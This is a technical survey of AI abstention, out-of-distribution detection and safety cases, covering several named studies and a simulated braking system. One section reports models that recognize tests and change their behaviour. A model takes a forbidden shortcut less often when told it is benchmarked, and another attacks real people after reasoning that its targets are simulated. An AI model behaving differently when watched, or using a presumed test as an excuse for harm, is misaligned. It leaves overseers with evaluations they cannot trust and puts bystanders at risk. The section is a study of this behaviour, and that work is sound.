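### Kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the questions on which a model should abstain into six kinds. The table gives an example of each and adds two kinds from other research: made-up names and problems too hard for the model.

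| Kind | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Is there life elsewhere in our galaxy? | Explain that nobody knows |
| False premise | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | Point out that she won two |
| Stale | Who holds the marathon world record? | Give the date of the information, or search |
| Subjective | Is opera better than jazz? | Explain that it depends on taste |
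| Missing context | My dog needs 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much is that? | Ask for the dog's weight |
| Unclear intent | What is the population of Georgia? | Ask whether the user means the country or the US state |
| Made-up name | When did the Beatles release "Turquoise Submarine"? | Report no record of the song |
| Too hard for this model | An Olympiad problem | Admit failure, or use a tool |

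These kinds overlap, since the question about the song also has a false premise. Stale questions resemble the concept shift that Hodge and colleagues describe, because their correct answers change while their wording stays the same.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups questions that a language model can't answer by the reason it can't answer them. Under data uncertainty, the question has no single objective answer because it is ambiguous or lacks information. Under model uncertainty, an answer exists, but this particular model can't find it without help. The right response depends on the reason. If a question leaves out a dog's weight that the answer depends on, the model should ask the user, because a web search can't supply it. Asking the user for clarification wouldn't help if the model simply can't solve an Olympiad problem.

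A tester can write data-uncertain questions in advance, for example by deleting a number from a sum. Model uncertainty depends on the model, so an Olympiad problem that a small model cannot answer may be an ordinary test item for a large one.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tests whether a threshold on the model's uncertainty about its answer is enough to decide when to abstain. It divides questions into three groups: answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. Detecting unanswerable questions required a different signal from detecting wrong answers to answerable ones. The result held for five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and for real users' questions that contained false assumptions. Li and colleagues made much the same point about image classifiers.

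### How a model recognizes a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) partly traces how a language model separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, using a sparse autoencoder. At each token, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The autoencoder rewrites that list as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept.

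The search for features that respond to unfamiliar names had four steps:

1. Ask the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. Count a name as known if the model gets at least two facts right and as unknown if it gets them all wrong, and drop the rest.
2. Record which features are active at the last token of each name.
3. Score each feature by how much more often it is active on unknown names than on known ones:

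$$s = f_{unknown} - f_{known}$$

4. Take the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name is highest, so that it has to work for all of them.

A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75 (0.80 − 0.05). Reversing the subtraction finds features for known names. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the best known-name feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The best unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". These unknown names are much like the foils in the over-claiming questionnaire.

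To test whether the features affect the model's behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer use that feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented details about a player who doesn't exist. Larger models showed the same pattern more weakly.

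The unknown-name feature also reduced how much later parts of the network drew on the name when retrieving facts. This suggests the feature blocks recall as well as encouraging refusal.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologized that it had no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. These features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and an unfamiliar name makes them more active.

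A familiar name turns off the model's "can't answer" features. For Michael Jordan, features for the player activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features for the unfamiliar name Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

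The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. His name was familiar enough to weakly activate some of the "known answer" features, and these suppressed the refusal, even though recognizing a name doesn't mean that the model can recall a paper by that person. The model then produced a plausible title from the right field. When the researchers substantially reduced the "known answer" features, it eventually declined. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, those features stayed inactive and the model declined without intervention.

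This account is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Even so, the Karpathy case is useful for choosing probes. A question about an invented name mostly tests whether the default refusal works, while a question about an obscure detail of a famous person's life tests whether a familiar name switches that refusal off too easily. The model could refuse every question about invented names and still make up details about famous people.

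### Results on AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to catch models that abstain too often. They made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence, which left questions such as "How much did she pay in total?" They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and used another language model to judge whether each model had abstained. The judge matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

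The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from almost 100% on a set of famous unknowns to almost zero on a medical dataset. The average share was about the same across Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Reasoning training, which rewards a model for correct final answers after it has written out a long chain of reasoning, made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the versions they had been trained from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When they raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to 4,096, it answered more questions correctly but abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning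 models.

### Reasoning models since then

Later tests mostly confirm that reasoning training makes abstention harder. Ren and colleagues gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and told them to respond with either an answer, "Data Uncertain" or "Model Uncertain". Their score for model uncertainty combines the share of its unsolved questions that a model marked "Model Uncertain" with the share of those marks that were right. The table shows mathematics results for three Qwen3 models, each in a version that answers with a long chain of reasoning ("thinking") and one that doesn't.

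| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, thinking | Model-uncertainty score, ordinary | Model-uncertainty score, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 77.7% | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.4% | 80.4% | 52.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.9% | 80.0% | 84.8 | 0.0 |

The thinking version of the largest model never correctly marked a problem as too hard for it. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning training strongly biases models towards assuming a solution exists, so they attribute their failures to the question. But the two smaller models got better at identifying general-knowledge questions that were too hard for them. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, had the highest model-uncertainty score on mathematics, at 89.5, so reasoning training doesn't always cause the problem.

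A weakness of the score is that it gives a model credit for declining a problem it could have solved, because a declined problem counts as unsolved. Readers therefore need accuracy as well to interpret the score. On the knowledge questions, GPT-5 mini scored 48.9 for model uncertainty but answered only 2.4% correctly.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, also compared models with people. They analysed the answers of 83 participants who judged whether questions were answerable and then either answered them or explained what was missing. Every reasoning model abstained less reliably than people did. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the reasoning models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones. The models usually mentioned the missing information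 within the first quarter of their reasoning, and the rest was largely wasted. The ordinary versions of the same models were better at abstaining than at answering.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the newest models Ren and colleagues tested were GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Neither result shows how often the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, abstain when they should.

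A model may fail to abstain even though its internal state contains the information that it should. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with a flaw, such as a missing condition. Some models failed by inventing what was missing, for example a $9.99 handling charge that the question never mentioned. Others noticed the flaw but kept trying to solve the problem until they ran out of tokens. On one problem with an undefined operation ⊗, a model repeatedly considered that information might be missing but never stopped to answer "I don't know".

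The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at intervals and asked for an answer. In more than half the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it gave a correct "I don't know" at one of these points. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the models' internal activity whether a problem was answerable. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models.

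This is good evidence that the information is present, but weaker evidence for the title's claim that the models "err knowingly", because a classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. That request tells the models that the problem is unanswerable, so their correct explanations are weaker evidence than the unprompted abstentions.

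The best support comes from their remedy, which monitored this internal signal and prompted the model to abstain when it grew strong. The weakest model's abstention rate on flawed problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on sound problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. The strongest model's abstention rate rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, while its accuracy fell by 1.5 points. If the signal had carried no information about which problems were flawed, the extra abstentions would have been just as common on sound problems.

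### Why training rewards guessing

Tests are usually scored in a way that rewards guessing. Suppose a test has 100 questions and gives one point for each correct answer. A model can solve 60 of them and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It gets 60 points if it abstains on the hard questions and about 64 if it guesses. Training that uses this score as its reward will favour guessing, even though it produces about 36 wrong answers. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, credit this explanation to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025).

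Arora and colleagues change the reward so that a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0, and a fallback such as "I don't know" earns an amount $c$ between 0 and 1. By Chow's rule, the model should then fall back whenever its chance of answering correctly is below $c$. With $c = 0.8$, it should fall back whenever its chance of error is above 20%.

Standard reinforcement learning often fails to teach a model this rule. It adjusts the model by comparing the outcomes of several attempts, and there is almost nothing to compare once the model nearly always does the same thing. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, agents trained with two standard algorithms and a fallback reward of 0.4 soon went to the safe square every time and never solved the maze again. When the reward was 0.1, the agent trained with one of the algorithms almost stopped using the safe square.

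To avoid this, Arora and colleagues maximize

$$J = (1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the chance of success and $p_E$ the chance of error on a given task. The first term falls without limit as $p_S$ approaches zero, so a model that always falls back remains under strong pressure to try. We can work out what this favours in a simple case. Suppose every attempt at a problem succeeds with a fixed probability $s$, and the model only chooses how often to attempt it. If $s$ is at least $c$, the best choice is to attempt it every time. Otherwise, the best share of attempts is

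$$a = \frac{1-c}{1-s}$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $s = 0.1$, the model should try 22% of the time, whereas under the plain reward it should always abstain. These attempts produce some errors, but they give the model a chance to learn to solve the problem.

Arora and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, each with an instruction about how cautious to be, and tested it on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model gave wrong answers to 79.1% of problems with the most optimistic instruction, which corresponds to ordinary training, and to 8.9% with the most cautious one. The share of problems it solved was only 3.1 percentage points lower with the cautious instruction. If the model never abstained with the optimistic instruction, about one in five of its answers was right, compared with about two in three with the cautious one.

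The caution also carried over to unfamiliar subjects. On AbstentionBench, which covers history, medicine and other subjects absent from the training problems, a score that penalizes both missed and unnecessary abstentions rose from 0.472 at $c = 0.2$ to 0.677 at $c = 0.8$. A standard chat model of the same size scored 0.590. In Minesweeper, where the fallback was to avoid mines without finishing the board, a fallback reward of 0.5 cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised wins from 67.4% to 77.4%. Arora and colleagues haven't tried the method on coding agents or long tasks, where it may be harder to define a safe fallback.

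### Questions about an image nobody supplied

Asking about an image without attaching one is an especially clean test for models that accept both text and images, because no correct description of the image exists. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Mirage* with 20 categories of question. They counted a failure when a model described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, failed more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in benchmark tests, most failed 90% to 100% of the time.

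The invented details could cause harm. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without supplying any images. Overall, the model diagnosed a disease more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer, and its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, a diagnostic app could still return an urgent diagnosis.

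Ordinary benchmark scores can hide this fault. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the researchers removed the images. Some of that accuracy comes from chance on multiple-choice questions, and many questions also contain clues to the answer. On a test about chest X-rays, a small text-only model trained on such clues beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model that examines the image and one that mostly guesses from the question can therefore get similar scores on these benchmarks. The two models are another example of functions that agree on familiar data, and removing the image is a way to tell them apart.

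*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with unrelated, blank or noisy images. On 19,004 samples, 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence at rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. The researchers then added a separate detector that uses CLIP to check whether the image matches the question and withholds the answer if it doesn't. This cut the rate to 7.5%, although the detector sorted only 83.5% of inputs correctly into related, unrelated, and blank or noisy. The detector protects users but doesn't change the underlying model, which would still invent a description.

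*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains the model itself to decline to answer. The paper distinguishes a blank image from a real image of the right kind that isn't the one in question, such as another patient's scan. The blank image is comparable to a far-OOD input and the wrong scan to a near-OOD one, so a tester should include both.

### When the model recognizes the test

Unlike an image classifier, a capable language model can treat an input as part of a test, and an odd input may reveal the test. If the model then behaves differently, its response doesn't represent how it behaves in ordinary use.

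Recent models often recognize that they are being tested, and they don't always say so. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching the model's output for comments about tests would therefore miss most of these cases.

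Anthropic has tried to use a model's internal activity to measure how often it recognises a test. For its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each transcript. A judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, 43% of transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

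A small experiment on the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from one task. The added line might also have worked as a hint to behave well, whether or not the model had already recognized the test.

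Probe results are less informative when a model recognizes the probes as tests. In the earlier worked example, a sound component failed 5% of probes and a faulty one 40%. Suppose a faulty model recognizes half the probes and responds to those as a sound model would. It fails 22.5% of all the probes. One pass then lowers a 10% chance of a fault to 8.3% instead of 6.6%, and one failure raises it to 33% instead of 47%. If the model recognized every probe, the results would provide no evidence about how it behaves outside tests.

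Believing that it is being tested can make a model behave better or worse. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. But in July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

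A model's belief that it is being tested can therefore be wrong, and can serve as an excuse for bad behaviour as well as a reason for good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

Testers can reduce the problem by choosing probes that resemble ordinary use. People forget to attach images, misremember song titles and leave out their dog's weight, so these probes contain few cues that they are tests. An elaborate scenario with an obvious temptation contains many more. For such scenarios, testers can run the same task with and without cues that it is a test, as peralice did, and report both rates.

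## What probe results contribute to a safety case

Probe results usually describe one component, but before a car or an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer has to show that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A common way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. In the process Hodge and colleagues describe, engineers work out how each learned component could contribute to the system's hazards, derive safety requirements for that component, and collect evidence that it meets them.

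### From a hazard to evidence

One hazard for the car with the European sign classifier is entering a junction without stopping. The classifier contributes to this hazard if it misreads a stop sign, or if it gives an ordinary label to an unlisted sign that also means "stop". Engineers might therefore require it to read 99.9% of legible stop signs correctly within the operational design domain (ODD), and to abstain on at least 95% of unlisted signs. Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable requirements of this kind, such as a stated detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, because developers can't test against a requirement for "a robust OOD detector".

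The strength of this evidence depends on how well the earlier steps were done. For example, if nobody thought of the stop signs that road workers hold, the classifier could meet both requirements and the car could still fail to stop at roadworks.

Probe results can enter this argument at four points.

| Stage | Use of probes | Example of a failure | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the ODD | Check that its limits are realistic | Errors begin at 150 metres of visibility, but the ODD allows 100 | Narrow the ODD or improve the classifier |
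| Preparing the data | Find gaps in the training data | The classifier misreads one class of sign at night | Collect more night pictures |
| Accepting a model | Check it against its requirements | It reads too few snowy stop signs correctly | Retrain or reject the model |
| Validating the runtime monitor | Measure detection and false-alarm rates | It accepts most signs from a withheld class | Change the threshold or the monitor |

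To avoid leakage, engineers need fresh probes at each point. Hodge and colleagues also want independent testers to verify the model before deployment.

### Three separate claims

A safety case may use probe results to support three different claims:

1. The component copes with unfamiliar inputs.
2. The detector flags unfamiliar inputs.
3. The system stays safe after the detector has flagged one.

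Each claim needs its own evidence. Pictures of snowy stop signs can support the first claim, and pictures of Chinese signs can support the second. For the third, engineers have to test what the car does after an input is flagged, for example when it is on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Waymo's taxis in San Francisco detected when they needed confirmation at a dark traffic signal, but the replies came too slowly.

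A simple calculation shows why a high detection rate isn't enough. Suppose the detector flags a share $d$ of unfamiliar inputs, the fallback fails in a share $f$ of the flagged cases, and the component responds wrongly to a share $q$ of the inputs that the detector accepts. If every wrong response is unsafe, the share of unfamiliar inputs with an unsafe outcome is

$$d f + (1-d)\,q$$

If the detector catches 99% of out-of-distribution inputs, the fallback fails on 10% of those caught, and the component is wrong on 40% of those missed, the system fails on 10.3% of out-of-distribution inputs. A perfect detector would lower this only to 10%, while a fallback that failed 1% of the time would lower it to 1.4%.

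The detector can even make the system less safe. If the component is wrong on only 5% of unfamiliar inputs, the unsafe share is 5% without a detector and about 10% with one, because the car often switches to an unreliable fallback when the component would have been right.

In their review, Hodge and colleagues criticize authors who treat "unfamiliar" as if it meant "unsafe", since an autonomous system can meet an unknown situation and handle it safely. They also warn that a component that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. Outside the ODD, though, the manufacturer can't guarantee safety even if the component works correctly, because the safety case assumes that the system stays inside it.

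### A braking system with a public safety case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, its data and a complete safety case for its learned component. They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages are scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument, and the six stages together require 34 documents, datasets and other pieces of evidence.

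The ODD is very narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. SMIRK decides whether to brake as follows:

1. The radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an OOD detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
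4. A set of rules checks that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't flying.
5. If the combined result is confident enough, the car brakes at full power.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian (ghost braking), which can also be fatal and which the driver has almost no chance to counteract. They therefore required the component to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports an imminent collision, and to reject false detections that don't resemble the training data.

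The OOD detector addresses only ghost braking. It runs after the network has reported a pedestrian, and it can only stop the car from braking. If the network misses someone who looks unfamiliar, the detector never examines the image. If the detector rejects a real pedestrian, it adds to the other hazard, which is failing to brake for a person.

The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into far fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on familiar pictures usually reconstructs them better than unfamiliar ones. If $x_i$ are the $n$ original pixel values and $x'_i$ the reconstructed ones, SMIRK rejects the picture when

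$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)^2 > 0.004$$

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but an unfamiliar object changed the total error too little to be detected. The final version uses only the area around the supposed pedestrian, so its results on unfamiliar objects don't show whether it would detect fog.

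The probes were five geometric shapes that crossed the road in front of the car. Cylinders appeared in the development data, spheres and cones in the developers' own tests, and cubes and pyramids only in the final verification. Engineers from a company that hadn't worked on the network led the verification. Borg and colleagues also used different pedestrian figures in each of the three sets.

### SMIRK's test results

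The table shows the final verification results for the network alone and with the OOD detector.

| Measure | Requirement | Network alone | With OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

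The network alone had too many false positives, and the detector solved that problem. It rejected every shape that the network had mistaken for a pedestrian and cut the false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23. The remaining 23 were real pedestrians whose outlines the network had placed badly, so braking for them would have been right. The false positive count therefore does not measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

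But the detector also raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. More than nine in ten of the additional misses were images of a man, and the only man in the verification data was a road worker. The training data contained no road workers, but the description of SMIRK's ODD includes male ones. The detector may have correctly identified him as unlike the training data, but it should not have rejected him.

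The developers' own tests gave almost no warning of this. In those tests, which used two other pedestrian figures, the detector raised the number of misses only from 173 to 193.

The written requirement for the last row of the table is that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the component misses the pedestrian at most once. Borg and colleagues allow 3% of sequences to fall short of this instead of 1%, and conclude that SMIRK passes. Under the written limit, the network passes on its own but fails once the detector is added.

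The detector's value depends on what the car encounters. Within 80 metres, it caused new misses in about 1.8% of the pedestrian images and removed false positives equal in number to about 5% of the shape images. If both errors were equally harmful, the detector would do more good than harm only if at least a quarter of the objects on a collision course were not pedestrians. The errors are not equally harmful, since a missed pedestrian is the more severe hazard but also the easier one for a driver to correct.

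Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian, including the road worker in four of the scenarios, and never for a shape. Two of the 25 original pedestrian scenarios ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed when it hit them. Both counted as passes because SMIRK was only required to start braking.

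These system tests matter because image-by-image results don't measure how errors add up during an encounter. Once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly regardless of later images, so one wrong rejection can cancel the braking for a real pedestrian. However, even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample, passing all of them would only rule out failure rates above about 11%.

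Borg and colleagues conclude that they have sufficient evidence that the component is safe within its ODD, but they describe several limits. They switched the detector off for objects less than 10 metres away because it was unreliable there. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature and all the shapes shared another, simpler one, so more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The simulated world had almost no variation except moving clouds, and it contained only what the researchers had added. The tests therefore support the claim that the detector flags simple shapes in this simulator, but they provide little evidence about whether it would flag deer or windblown rubbish on a real road.

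### Retesting after a change

Engineers often retrain a network after its first safety case, for example to add pictures of road workers. Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2023), reports that the performance of OOD detectors varied between networks at different stages of training. A detection rate therefore applies only to the version of the network on which it was measured.

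The probes need repeating after retraining. This applies most directly to detectors that use the classifier's outputs or features, since retraining changes both. The probes are needed even if accuracy on familiar pictures hasn't changed, because the 50 copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary pictures but differed widely on pixelated ones. A separate detector such as SMIRK's autoencoder stays the same when engineers retrain only the main network, but the retrained network may send it different images, so the combined results need checking again.

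Henriksson also proposes a way to connect a detector's threshold to a safety requirement. For each threshold, engineers calculate the coverage, meaning the share of inputs the detector accepts, and the risk, meaning the error rate on those inputs. Suppose a network makes errors on 2% of all inputs, but on 0.5% of the accepted inputs when the detector rejects 10%. If the requirement allows a risk of 0.5%, the coverage is 90%, and the rest of the system has to handle the other 10% without the network. After retraining, the same threshold may give a different risk and coverage, so engineers have to recalculate both.

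### Integrity levels and error rates

Safety standards assign functions to integrity levels according to how dangerous a failure would be. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) compared these levels with AI error rates. In aviation, the levels correspond very roughly to one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk functions and one in a billion hours for the most critical. Some standards do not assign failure rates to software, so Lohn uses the figures only as a guide.

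A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every wrong label counted as a failure, even the most lenient aviation level would require an accuracy of

$$1-\frac{0.001}{36{,}000} \approx 0.99999997$$

The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 were wrong more than 1% of the time. Models have improved since then, but a safety case may require a much lower error rate, and proving that rate by testing would take more than 100 million independent pictures classified without a mistake.

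The comparison is too strict for most systems, because one wrong label in a stream of pictures rarely causes an accident. As Lohn explains, integrity levels apply to functions, and engineers can build a reliable function from less reliable parts. Two independent components can share a demanding requirement, and a driver who can intervene makes it less demanding. But the components have to be independent, and two networks trained on the same clear-weather pictures might well fail together in fog.

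Lohn also argues that detecting unfamiliar inputs is often not enough. A car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger, so it has to choose between swerving and staying in its lane however strange the scene. For such systems, certifiers need to know how often the component fails on unfamiliar inputs. Lohn suggests a new kind of integrity level that groups inputs by how unfamiliar they are and sets an acceptable failure rate for each group. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

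| Inputs | Share of all inputs | Failure rate | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98.9% | 0.1% | 989 |
| Near-OOD | 1% | 2% | 200 |
| Far-OOD | 0.1% | 50% | 500 |

Far-OOD inputs make up 0.1% of the total but cause nearly 30% of the failures. Probe tests can provide the failure rates for the last two rows, but engineers have to estimate each row's share of inputs from driving or flight data, because the tester chose how many unfamiliar inputs to include in the probe tests.

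The groups also need careful definitions. Lohn damaged 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, each at ten levels of severity, and tested five networks on them. Accuracy often fell gradually as the damage increased, so a requirement that covers "snow" without specifying how much is hard to test. The pattern of damage also mattered, since many small patches lowered accuracy more than one large patch that hid about as much of the picture.

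### Finding the domain in which a component works

Engineers describe an ODD in human terms, such as rain, fog and types of road. Ryan and McDermid argued in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024) that this can give false confidence because a neural network works with arrays of numbers. The network may easily handle weather that is difficult for people but fail on something they find trivial. In the paper's example, an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus.

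Ryan and McDermid propose designing the component for a human-written operational design domain (ODD), then examining the trained model to find out where it actually works. Engineers would use any gaps between the two in their safety analysis and to build better monitors. They would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous and they had no more effective way to deal with it, since retraining can open new gaps. Ryan and McDermid don't offer a method for examining the model this way and say they are unsure whether it is feasible.

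Probe tests can expose gaps between the written operational design domain (ODD) and the images that the detector accepts. In SMIRK, for example, the detector rejected images of a road worker even though the ODD covers him. Engineers can't tell from those images alone whether the cause was the man's clothes, their colour or his shape against the road, and they need to know that before they can predict who else the detector will reject. They could find out by changing one of these at a time in the simulator.

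### Monitoring the ODD in flight

Some limits of an ODD are easy to monitor because ordinary sensors measure them. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested this at the German Aerospace Center. A drone with a downward-facing camera stood in for an imagined air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing site. The drone carried a neural network to detect people, who were represented by mannequins.

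The ODD for the network covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical and a fixed area of the airfield. Torens and colleagues chose these limits from the available training data and their engineering judgement. The monitor checks them with position, speed and attitude data instead of the camera image.

In October 2022 the researchers made twelve flights and deliberately broke at least one limit on six of them, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images and measured the network's precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and recall (the share of the mannequins it found).

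| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The result supports the chosen limits, since the network worked much better inside them. But it still missed 13% of the mannequins there, and the ODD monitor would not flag those misses because height, speed, angle and position were all within the limits. A drone that hovers for a few seconds gets several chances to find each person, though a network that misses someone in one picture may well miss them in the next.

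On the last flight, Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. They compared brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the share of the picture made up of edges. The first three hardly changed. The edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 in the comparison images, so a threshold between those values would separate the two sets. One flight with one kind of blur is weak evidence for any particular threshold, but it shows that a monitor without the edge measure could easily miss this fault.

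In these tests, the monitors were not connected to the autopilot, so the flights provide evidence about the network and the monitors but not about whether an air taxi would abort a landing safely after a warning. A safe abort depends partly on how early the warning comes. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (2022) describes monitors that learn to predict from a sequence of observations when a system is about to leave its ODD, which would give more time for a fallback.

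Torens and Gupta, in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (2025), want to use one formal model of the ODD to specify the monitor and to generate simulated test scenarios, including some at the edges of the domain. This keeps the tests and the monitor consistent, but a condition missing from the model, such as dew on the lens, could be missing from both.

### Current standards and guidance

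ISO 26262, the long-established safety standard for car electronics, deals with malfunctions and was not written with neural networks in mind. According to Henriksson, roughly two thirds of the software techniques it lists for the highest integrity level either don't apply to machine learning or need adapting. One is fault injection, in which engineers corrupt a value to test how well the software handles the error, but corrupting one of a network's millions of weights would reveal little about the network.

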